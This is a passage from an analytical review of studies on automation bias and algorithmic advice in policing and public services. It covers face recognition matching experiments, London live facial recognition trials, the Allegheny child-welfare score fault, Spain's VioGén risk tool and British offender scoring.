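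People can still contribute despite this shortfall. Carragher and Hancock cite Phillips and colleagues (2018), who combined judgements that people and algorithms had made independently and got better results than either achieved alone. Much of that advantage disappears when people see the algorithm's verdict first and have to decide how much weight to give it.

### What a "same person" label does

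Researchers disagree about why a wrong verdict misleads people. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces with verdicts from a fictitious system that was right on 60 per cent of pairs, wrong on 20 per cent and undecided on the rest. People were most accurate when the verdict was correct. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that verdicts draw attention away from the faces. If so, people should become worse at telling faces apart. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, argue that people can still tell faces apart as well as before but need less resemblance to call them a match.

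Signal detection theory offers a way to test this. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the viewer some impression of similarity, and that she answers "same" when the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Her sensitivity is how well her impressions separate pairs that show one person from pairs that show two. Her decision criterion is the cut-off, which works like the software's match threshold. She can lower it without changing her sensitivity.

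Let H be the share of same-person pairs that she correctly calls "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that she wrongly calls "same". The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means she is guessing. A positive c means she leans towards "different", and a negative c means she leans towards "same".

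Howard and colleagues gave 12 difficult pairs of faces, on paper and with no time limit, to 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They left out 33 who misjudged pairs of famous faces. About a third of the rest saw no labels, while the others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair. The researchers had assigned these labels so that half were wrong.

| | No label | Label "same person" | Label "different people" |
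|---|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs judged "same" (H) | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Different-person pairs judged "same" (F) | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

For the "same person" label, z(0.72) is about 0.58 and z(0.25) is about −0.67, so sensitivity (d′) is roughly 1.25 and the criterion (c) is roughly 0.05. The margins of error for sensitivity overlapped across all three conditions, but the criterion clearly differed between the two labels. Howard and colleagues concluded that labels bias people's decisions and do not distract them from the faces.

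Their result is good evidence against a large loss of attention, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Sensitivity was slightly lower with "same person" labels, there were only 12 pairs, and the volunteers could look for as long as they liked. Somebody with only a few seconds might both look less carefully and accept a weaker resemblance as a match. The effect was modest. When two different people were wrongly labelled "same person", volunteers still disagreed or said "not sure" three times out of four.

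In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people's criterion, or how readily they answered "same" rather than "different", changed no more with a system than without one. This is consistent with Howard's finding because the accurate systems gave "same" and "different" verdicts equally often, so their effects on the criterion would cancel out on average. Live police alerts, in contrast, push people only towards "same".

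The volunteers responded in much the same way whether they were told the labels came from a computer or a person. Switching the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false acceptances by 8.7 points for the computer and 8.3 points for the person. Yet 18 per cent of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces, while only 8 per cent said they distrusted computers' ability. Apparent automation bias in face matching may therefore be a more general tendency to lean towards any earlier opinion. If so, an officer might be just as open to a colleague's suggestion as to a computer's.

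### Scores and background facts as sources of bias

Many systems display a similarity score as well as a match. A score could show people which matches are doubtful, but adding one made no significant difference to performance in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) looked for subtler effects among 110 members of the public in London. Only 16 of the 160 pairs of faces showed different people. Participants judged each pair unaided, then again after seeing the output of a real algorithm, which made no mistakes. One group saw scores and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch".

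Both groups improved by about the same amount. Nobody reached 100 per cent, although accepting every output would have achieved it. The group that saw scores became much more confident when the score was far above the threshold, but only a little more confident when it was close. The group that saw only verdicts raised their confidence about equally for every match. They were also more inclined to answer "match", even before seeing the verdict.

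Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing scores. However, another 111 people, who were told nothing about a computer, leaned towards "match" about as much as the group shown verdicts without scores. So the scores may have reduced a habit that people develop anyway when most pairs match, rather than one caused by the verdicts. The algorithm never erred, so the experiment could not show whether scores help people catch mistakes.

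In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how people respond to scores that carry no information by assigning the scores at random. The 149 participants were American adults recruited online; the study did not aim to recruit police or professional examiners. Each participant did two simulated searches, comparing a real surveillance image of a suspect with three candidates whom a system had supposedly found. The candidates were lookalikes from the internet and never included the offender, so the right answer was always "none of them".

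In one search, all the faces were of white men, and the candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, all were Black men, and each candidate came with a fact about his past. One had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the military. The researchers shuffled which face got which score or fact.

| What participants saw beside the face | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of wrong identifications |
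|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they identified. The 110 people who picked somebody in the search with scores spread their choices almost evenly. A criminal record only slightly changed the similarity ratings, but the man who had one received about half of the 84 wrong identifications in his search.

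Stewart and Kukucka treat the ratings as evidence of automation bias. But in an investigation, decisions matter more than ratings, and the scores had no detectable effect on decisions. The study may have missed an effect because even the lowest score, 84, sounds high, and no group saw the same faces without scores. All three scores could therefore have encouraged people to pick somebody.

The difference between scores and background facts is also hard to interpret, because the race of the faces changed along with the kind of information. Most participants were white, and people generally find faces of another race harder to match, which may have left them more open to suggestion. Many also paid little attention, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a check of six simple statements about what they had seen. This inattention may explain why about 22 people chose the man who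 had been in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect they noticed his imprisonment but missed that it ruled him out.

### How far the results carry over to police

An officer at a live deployment can do more than compare two photos. She can ask the person's name, look at documents and watch him move, which might make false matches easier to catch than in these experiments. But she also sees false matches far less often. In London, about 1 alert in 200 is false, whereas half of the pairs in most of these experiments showed different people. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of the different-person pairs when these made up half of the total, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. Weatherford and colleagues (2021) found that rarity had this effect on professionals too. If the effect keeps growing as mismatches become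 rarer, officers may miss an even larger share of the false matches from a very accurate live system.

People may be able to spot some of the software's false matches, although some of the people it confuses will also look alike to an officer. In Carragher and Hancock's data, pairs of faces that were harder for the algorithm tended to be harder for people too, but the link was much weaker for pairs of different people (a correlation of −0.27) than for pairs of the same person (0.56). Poor images could make false matches harder to spot. According to Carragher and colleagues, Barragan and colleagues (2022) found that a system's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked.

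Retrospective searches usually give a detective a list of candidate faces, which is harder to judge than a single pair. In a 2015 study by White, Dunn and colleagues, as Carragher and Hancock describe it, people compared a photo with the eight most similar faces that commercial software had found among millions. They answered correctly for only 45 per cent of lists, both when the right person was on the list and when he was not. Passport officers who used such software every day made errors on more than half of the lists, as did students. Heyer and colleagues (2018) found that longer lists led to more errors among both novices and professional facial reviewers. People chose badly from lists in these studies, but we cannot tell how much of the error came from deference to the software, because no comparison group worked without it.

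Experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Passport officers in another study by White and colleagues (2014) matched faces no better on average than untrained people, with individual scores from 57 to 95 per cent. Forensic facial examiners, who specialise in comparing faces, do much better on matching tests, but Stewart and Kukucka cite average error rates of around 30 per cent for professional examiners on simulated searches. A patrol officer with no special training is probably closer in skill to the public than to these specialists. Many investigators probably are too, since a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

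People who are good at matching faces may still be easy to bias. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment by Dror and colleagues (2012) with working fingerprint examiners, whose software ranks possible matches much as face recognition does. The researchers shuffled the lists before giving them to the examiners, who spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Although the experiment used fingerprints rather than faces, it found that the software's supposed ranking influenced the decisions of trained people doing their usual job.

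## Do police officers and other officials follow algorithmic advice in controlled studies?

Experiments with advice on where to send a patrol or which family to investigate can test whether people give up a judgement they already hold. Experienced officials already have ideas about how robbers escape or which reports to worry about, whereas someone comparing two strangers' faces usually has no opinion about them before seeing the software's result. Few experiments with patrol or investigation advice have involved police officers.

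### Dutch police officers

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch officers three written scenarios in an online survey: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the suspects had fled, and a map showed two locations on escape routes that a mock AI system had predicted. The system recommended one location, and the officer chose where to go. The researchers modelled the mock system on one that the Dutch police were developing.

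The researchers had used interviews with officers to work out which location most would favour. In the robbery scenario, it was the one near the motorway, because people who rob cash machines usually flee in fast cars. The system recommended this location to some officers and the other one to the rest. Some officers also saw a short reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. About 400 officers were invited, and 124 completed at least one scenario, giving 294 decisions. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

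| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.4 points more when it matched their usual judgement. Giving a reason made no significant difference, although a study of this size could have missed a small effect. Trust was well above the midpoint of 4 even when the advice went against the officers' judgement.

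Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. Their evidence that officers follow such advice is weaker than their evidence that officers trust it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following a recommendation, a result that was barely statistically significant. If agreement affected decisions only through trust, a 0.4-point gap in trust would raise those odds by about 10 per cent. The link between trust and following is also only a correlation, and officers who had already settled on a location may have rated the advice more highly for that reason.

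The experiment included a group of officers who saw both locations but no recommendation, so their choices can be used to measure the effect of the advice. The researchers left this group out of the published analysis because it did not fit their hypotheses, but an earlier analysis included it. In the stabbing scenario, only 8 per cent of officers without advice chose the less likely location, and significantly more did so when the software recommended it without giving a reason. This is the experiment's clearest sign that officers deferred to advice against their professional judgement, but it comes from one scenario with about 25 officers in each group. Across all three scenarios, advice significantly affected officers' choices only when it matched their usual judgement.

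Selten and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, and it resembles selective adherence. But an unbiased officer should also trust software more when it agrees with her, if her own judgement is better than chance. Suppose she must choose between two routes. She picks the right one 80 per cent of the time, the software picks it 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

- They agree and are right: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
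- They agree and are wrong: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- They disagree and the software is right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- They disagree and the officer is right: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

The software is then right in 90 per cent of the cases where they agree (0.56 out of 0.62) and 37 per cent of those where they disagree (0.14 out of 0.38), so she should trust it far less when it contradicts her. To show that real officers distrust the software too much when it contradicts them, researchers would need to know which location was correct, but these scenarios were invented and neither location was correct.

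Selten and colleagues point out that officers who rely on their own judgement can catch a faulty recommendation unless they share the mistake. An officer who wrongly believes a neighbourhood is dangerous will probably accept a biased forecast that matches this belief and reject a fairer one.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, also wanted to test Dutch police, but serving officers hesitated to take part because of the debate about the EU's AI Act. The researchers recruited 12 retired officers instead, most of them formerly senior, and 180 members of the public. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a crime hotspot to patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. Some participants saw no explanation of the AI's choice, while others saw an explanation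 in text, visuals or both.

No type of explanation helped the public follow the assistant when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The retired officers showed no clear difference either, but only about three of them saw each type. Those who saw text and visuals together reported more trust but did not make better decisions. On average, the officers chose the correct hotspot in four rounds and the public in three. The researchers had decided in advance which hotspots counted as correct, and anybody who always followed the assistant would have got four rounds right. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work.

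### Civil servants and judges

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence. In their first experiment, members of the public saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some thought the prediction came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

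In a second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, it again made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. But participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Prejudice seems to have affected which advice they accepted, even when the advice came from an algorithm.

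In the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so the difference could also come from the job or from chance.

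Their null result on automation bias is narrow. Comparing an algorithm with a human expert shows whether people give extra weight to a computer's advice, but not how much weight they give to advice in general. Someone who wrongly deferred to both would produce the same null result.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites some evidence from judges' decisions in real cases. In research on bail in Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In a Maryland study of sentencing recommendations that contained human errors, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences.

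### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to send reports of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

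A fault then caused some of the database queries behind the score to wrongly return zeros. Many scores were still roughly right, but some were much too low or too high. The county disclosed the fault, and the researchers later calculated the correct scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those where the law or an open investigation had already determined the decision.

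This was a natural experiment, in which an outside event did roughly what an experimenter would have done. Nobody could ethically give false scores to workers deciding about real children. People in a laboratory know that no child will suffer if they make a mistake, so they may check less carefully than they would at work. They may also defer less because they know someone is testing them.

Decisions on cases affected by the fault also show that workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. But they did use the tool. The share of cases they investigated, among those that the tool labelled mandatory or would have, rose from 58 per cent before its introduction to 71 per cent afterwards.

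Workers were less successful when scores were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases displayed as mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault, compared with about 45 per cent of cases overall. We can't tell how many of the wrongly labelled families workers would have investigated anyway, because many may have had fairly high correct scores. Below the highest range of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers noticed overestimates.

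A recalculated score estimates risk better but can still be wrong, so a worker who departed from the wrong score was not necessarily right. Later events support the workers' judgement, however. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, and to 15 per cent of the rest.

The workers also did not need to recognise that the software was faulty. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, including information that the tool had miscalculated. They had also learnt to decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined after the tool's introduction would do as well. Because the researchers studied past decisions, they could not vary these conditions one at a time to find out which mattered most.

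### Military cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets, who were students and not serving officers, took part in May 2025. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. The researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had been to university.

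Participants had to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds, and some of the features were partly or fully hidden. After answering, most received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

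Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The paper's tables and text give different figures (14 versus 23 per cent in the tables, 6.5 versus 11.6 per cent in the text), but in both the cadets' rate is roughly 60 per cent of the public's. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing (8.5 versus 4.6 per cent), while the young members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. Neither group's responses differed significantly between the AI and the human analyst.

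The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge and experience of AI, and performance in practice rounds. Being a cadet was the only factor that significantly predicted errors.

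Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. In their own analysis, people with more knowledge and experience of AI did not make significantly fewer errors, which casts some doubt on this explanation. In the full nine-country survey, reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, and they answered three years later, after AI tools had become much more common.

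The cadets were also much better at the task than the public. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The researchers adjusted for practice performance, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

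The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, which would produce about 524 trials without this filter. The analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to count people who had already answered correctly, and so had no reason to switch, as having rejected correct advice.

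### The public and fake faces

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a Lancaster University study, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 adults recruited online to judge whether 80 faces were real photographs or AI-generated, which is a different task from face matching. Each face came with guidance that was attributed to either an AI or other people and was right half the time.

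Participants agreed with correct guidance on 30.3 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on 17.3 of 40. Pearson and colleagues take this as evidence that people used the guidance strategically. However, anyone with some skill at the task will agree more often with correct guidance, even if they ignore it. The researchers put accuracy without guidance at 67 per cent. At that rate, a person who ignored the guidance would agree with it on about 27 faces when it was correct and about 13 when it was wrong. The actual figures are both roughly 4 higher, so the guidance seems to have influenced people about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Overall accuracy was 66 per cent, almost the same as without guidance.

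Whether the guidance came from AI or a human made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to how often they agreed with it. But among those who received AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Trust in other people showed no such link among those who received human guidance. Because this is a correlation within one group, it is weaker evidence of an effect specific to AI than a difference between the groups would have been.

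### Why the results conflict

| Study | Who made the decisions | What could contradict the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | 124 Dutch police officers | Their knowledge of how suspects flee |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public and 1,345 civil servants | Other evidence about the teacher |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare hotline workers | The call and the family's records |
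| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young members of the public | The aircraft's visible features |
| Pearson and colleagues | 295 members of the public | The face itself |

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as automation bias. Some researchers define it as giving a computer more weight than a person. The evidence for that here is weak, since three of these studies compared the two and found no significant difference in how often people followed them. Others define it as following a wrong output despite evidence against it, which both the cadets and the public did when they switched to a wrong identification they could have checked. The distinction makes little difference to a person whom police stop by mistake, even if the officer would have believed a colleague just as easily.

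Prior opinion probably matters more than job title. Dutch officers knew how robbers escape, and call workers had dealt with many troubled families, so both could check the software's advice against their own judgement. Most young members of the public had no idea whose aircraft they were looking at. A police officer may know far more about a neighbourhood than a crime map shows, but nothing about a stranger whom a camera has just flagged. The resistance that Selten and colleagues found should therefore apply more to patrol advice than to face recognition.

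People are also better able to resist the advice if they can see the contrary evidence and form a view before the advice arrives. Participants in the aircraft task committed to an answer first, which may have made them more reluctant to switch. A live face recognition alert comes before the officer has any reason to look at the person, so she has no earlier answer to stick to.

The effect of high stakes is harder to predict. High stakes give people a reason to check the advice, but also a reason to prefer the mistake that will cause them less trouble. Hotline workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, perhaps because overlooking a child in danger seemed worse than making an unnecessary visit. An officer who fears releasing a violent man might question a low risk level and accept a high one. Participants in the survey experiments did not face such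 consequences.

Deference also depends on the kind of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, such as which engine is on fire. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do, where even good forecasts are often wrong and users soon see them fail. On this reasoning, police might defer more to a face match than to a prediction of reoffending.

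Of these studies, only the experiment by Selten and colleagues used serving police officers. None of the researchers gave serving officers a tool with known errors and compared their accuracy with that of colleagues working without it. They also did not test whether officers follow software more than they would follow another officer, or whether officers overlook a danger because the software raised no warning. The Dutch officers in the Selten experiment answered alone, without time pressure, and encountered the system only a few times. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly appears where people have long used highly reliable systems, and they call for research on officials who use such a system repeatedly.

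## How do officers treat these outputs at work, and what pushes them to comply?

Researchers have watched police officers use face recognition on the street and interviewed officers who work with risk scores. These studies had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much a tool changed officers' decisions. But the officers were doing their actual jobs, and their mistakes affected real people.

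### What observers saw in London

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition during real operations between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Fussey, a sociologist, watched the control room, spoke to the teams on the street and attended the briefings.

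Each alert went to officers in the control room, who compared the camera image with the watchlist photo. They were supposed to accept a match if it was more likely right than wrong. If they accepted it, they radioed a description to colleagues nearby, who stopped the person and checked their identity. The system produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray analysed 42 of them, leaving out three that came before a street team was in place and one repeat.

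| What happened after the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

Officers acted on 26 of the 42 alerts, or 62 per cent. If they had applied their standard accurately, more than half of the 22 people they stopped should have been correctly identified. Only 36 per cent were, although 22 stops are too few to rule out bad luck.

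The control room's checks probably did some good. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the checks prevented 16 wrong stops, though officers still made 14 others. But nobody confirmed the identities of the people whose matches were rejected, and some of them may have been wanted.

At first, in Stratford, the officers accepted all five alerts they could act on, and all five were wrong. They first rejected a match in the third of the six trials, because the woman in the watchlist photo was much older than the person on camera. Over the last four trials they rejected 16 of 37 alerts. Fussey and Murray saw the officers grow more confident in their own judgement, though the watchlists, locations and equipment were changing at the same time.

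Fussey and Murray describe a general "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to go after the person before settling whether the match was credible. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description while still comparing the faces, so that the street team would not lose sight of the person. Whenever they did, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room went on to reject the match.

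In the second Romford trial, street officers also made heavy use of handheld devices that received the alerts directly. These devices had no match threshold, so they also listed watchlist photos that were too dissimilar to trigger an alert in the control room. Street officers never refused a control room decision to stop somebody, but they frequently overruled decisions not to. At least five times, they made the decisive choice themselves. Two of these stops found wanted people, and the other three were mistakes based on matches that the control room rejected. One of the people stopped by mistake was a 14-year-old in school uniform, whom five plainclothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists into a side street before the control room had finished its assessment. The force had intended the devices partly as a second check on the control room, but they led to additional stops and did not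 prevent any.

Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes the presumption to intervene as a form of automation bias. Some of the stops fit that description. In Soho, an officer whose radio and tablet had both failed ran after a matched person himself, and a later review found important differences between the two photos. But a stop also lets officers check a match, and a short identity check can seem worthwhile to avoid letting a wanted man get away. We also don't know whether the same officers would have been more cautious about a colleague's tip.

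Hesitating could also be a mistake. During another Soho trial, one officer studied an alert and rejected it because the two faces seemed to differ in age. A second officer had already left the van and stopped the person, who was the only confirmed correct match of the day.

Fussey and two other sociologists, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes, argued in a 2021 paper that the software influences officers before they decide anything. Normally an officer becomes suspicious because she has noticed something about a person. With an alert, according to Computer Weekly's summary of their argument, the software selects the person first, and the officer then interprets what she sees with the alert in mind. This could help explain why she might take a nervous or uncooperative reply as confirmation, but it is an interpretation of how officers behaved, and the researchers did not measure the effect.

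### How live deployments have changed

The trials used a match threshold of 0.55, which the manufacturer recommended. The Metropolitan Police now uses at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to its 2026 press release *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The release reports that there were 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, that none led to an arrest, and that trained officers review every alert.

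An officer who stopped everyone the system flagged would have been wrong most of the time in 2018 but would nearly always be right now. The new figures therefore cannot show whether officers have become better at rejecting false matches. Few officers will have met one of the 12, and arrest counts do not include a stop that ends after half an hour without an arrest.

Some cameras have also moved from vans to lamp posts. In the Croydon pilot, staff monitored the cameras remotely while officers on the ground looked for the people the system had matched. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the force plans to use the same arrangement in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. As in the trials, the officer who makes the stop may not be the person who compared the photos. If street officers still never refuse a control room's decision to stop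 someone, only the remote staff really check the match.

As at Tooting Broadway, police in Manchester sometimes take no action on a correct alert. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 14 alerts in the city centre on 19 December 2025, all confirmed as correct. Officers took no action on seven. The register gives no reasons, so officers may have used their judgement or simply found that the person was no longer wanted. A week earlier, the force classed two of 15 alerts as true but unconfirmed, which may make the system look slightly more accurate than the confirmed alerts show.

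The Metropolitan Police have also begun a six-month pilot in which 100 officers photograph a person with a phone and search custody images for a match. According to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*, officers must first try other reasonable ways of identifying the person. Unlike the Romford devices, the phones show a match only above a threshold. The officer has usually talked to the person by then, so she has something to compare the result with. On the street, though, she is allowed to use the phone only if she suspects the person of an offence and of hiding their identity, and a wrong match to somebody with a criminal record would fit that suspicion.

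### VioGén and the 95 per cent

Spanish police have used the VioGén software since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer asks her questions and enters the answers, and the software computes one of five risk levels, from "not observed" to "extreme". Each level comes with protection measures. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes occasional discreet checks on the woman at the lowest levels and an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater than the software computed.

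In 95 per cent of cases, officers kept the risk level that Viogén computed. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, concludes from this figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that police are leaving the decision to the software. AlgorithmWatch attributes the figure to a 2014 study. Later audits and news reports give exactly the same number, so they are probably repeating it rather than measuring it again.

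High agreement alone cannot show that officers defer too much, especially with VioGén, where the officer enters the answers and her own view of the danger may already have influenced the result. Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, cites research on British and Canadian staff who supervised offenders and chose their inputs so that the scores matched their own judgement, which left them no need to override the scores. It is not known whether Spanish officers do the same.

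According to an extract from an audit of VioGén in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the risk level in only 5 per cent of cases, and did so less often when they felt overworked. An officer's workload does not change the danger a woman faces, so if this finding is right, some women got a lower level than a less hurried officer would have given them. The auditors warn that their sample did not represent victims or lawyers in general. Officers' feelings of overwork are also only a rough measure of caseload.

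Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has long run VioGén, explains this more favourably. He told ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the system tend to trust it, and that it reduces the biases in their own judgement. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, blames anchoring on the computed level, heavy caseloads and standard procedures that link each level to ready-made measures. Both explanations are plausible, but neither López-Ossorio nor Sanz Gallardo offers a measurement that would distinguish between them.

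Accepting a low risk level can have terrible consequences. Of 247 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a police assessment, 55 (22 per cent) had a "low" or "negligible" risk level, according to New York Times data that Sanz Gallardo cites. The officers did not necessarily ignore evidence of danger, since the women may have been too afraid to mention it. Calculating VioGén's error rate would also require knowing how many women received each level. As of 2024, the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to outside auditors, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas had to reconstruct the algorithm's workings from the outside.

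Spain overhauled the system in January 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, the main changes in VioGén 2 are that it has no "no risk" level, officers must record more about the woman's circumstances, and each woman gets a personal protection plan. Removing the lowest level may not make officers more willing to disagree with the software, but accepting its rating will no longer leave a woman classed as facing no risk. The 95 per cent figure describes the old version, and Sanz Gallardo gives no equivalent for the new one.

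### What British officers say about risk scores

Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, predicted whether a suspect would commit a violent offence, a non-violent offence or no offence over the next two years. It used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Babuta and Oswald's *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* describes HART's role in choosing suspects for rehabilitation but gives no figures on how often custody officers departed from its result, so there is little evidence that the tool swayed them. According to Marciniak, HART was no longer in use by 2022. He links the withdrawal of several such tools to civil rights concerns, poor effectiveness and the difficulty of maintaining them.

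Babuta and Oswald interviewed 13 representatives of British law enforcement agencies in 2019 about data analytics more generally. One said that officers often disagree with the algorithm and that it would be worrying if they stopped. A second doubted whether such disagreement was always good, because "professional judgement might just be another word for bias". Another described how an output gets "into the head" of the officer. These remarks are evidence that deference is not universal, but they are individual impressions of colleagues' behaviour, and an officer who complains about a score can still follow it.

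In 2018 Marciniak interviewed seven people at a medium-sized English force that had been scoring known offenders since 2016. They included a chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant and two offender managers. All seven were "power users" of the scoring software, so they probably liked it more than their colleagues did.

The force calculates a person's score by multiplying two numbers. One is the predicted risk of reoffending, based on the person's offences over the previous two years. The other is a harm score, which adds up points for every offence in the person's career, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. A man with one murder and two burglaries on his record would have a harm score of 180, however long ago he committed them, so his overall score could be high even if he had done little wrong recently. Officers could see both parts of the score and how recent the offences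 were, and could open the files behind them.

The interviewees used this access to question the scores. The chief inspector described a woman who appeared on a list of the most wanted offenders because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry, but never charged her. Officers looked at the file, saw what had raised her score and removed her from the list. In another case, officers had treated a domestic incident between two brothers as minor until a colleague asked why one brother scored so highly. His history suggested that he might really stab the other, and the police put stronger protection in place.

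Officers also worried about people the software had missed. One woman received threats by post that escalated until somebody stabbed her, but there was no earlier record to produce a high score. The neighbourhood sergeant cared about persistent low-level disorder in the town centre, which mattered to residents but added little to anybody's score. The chief inspector admitted that when several high scorers competed for attention, he chose between them by gut instinct and could deal with perhaps the top one or two.

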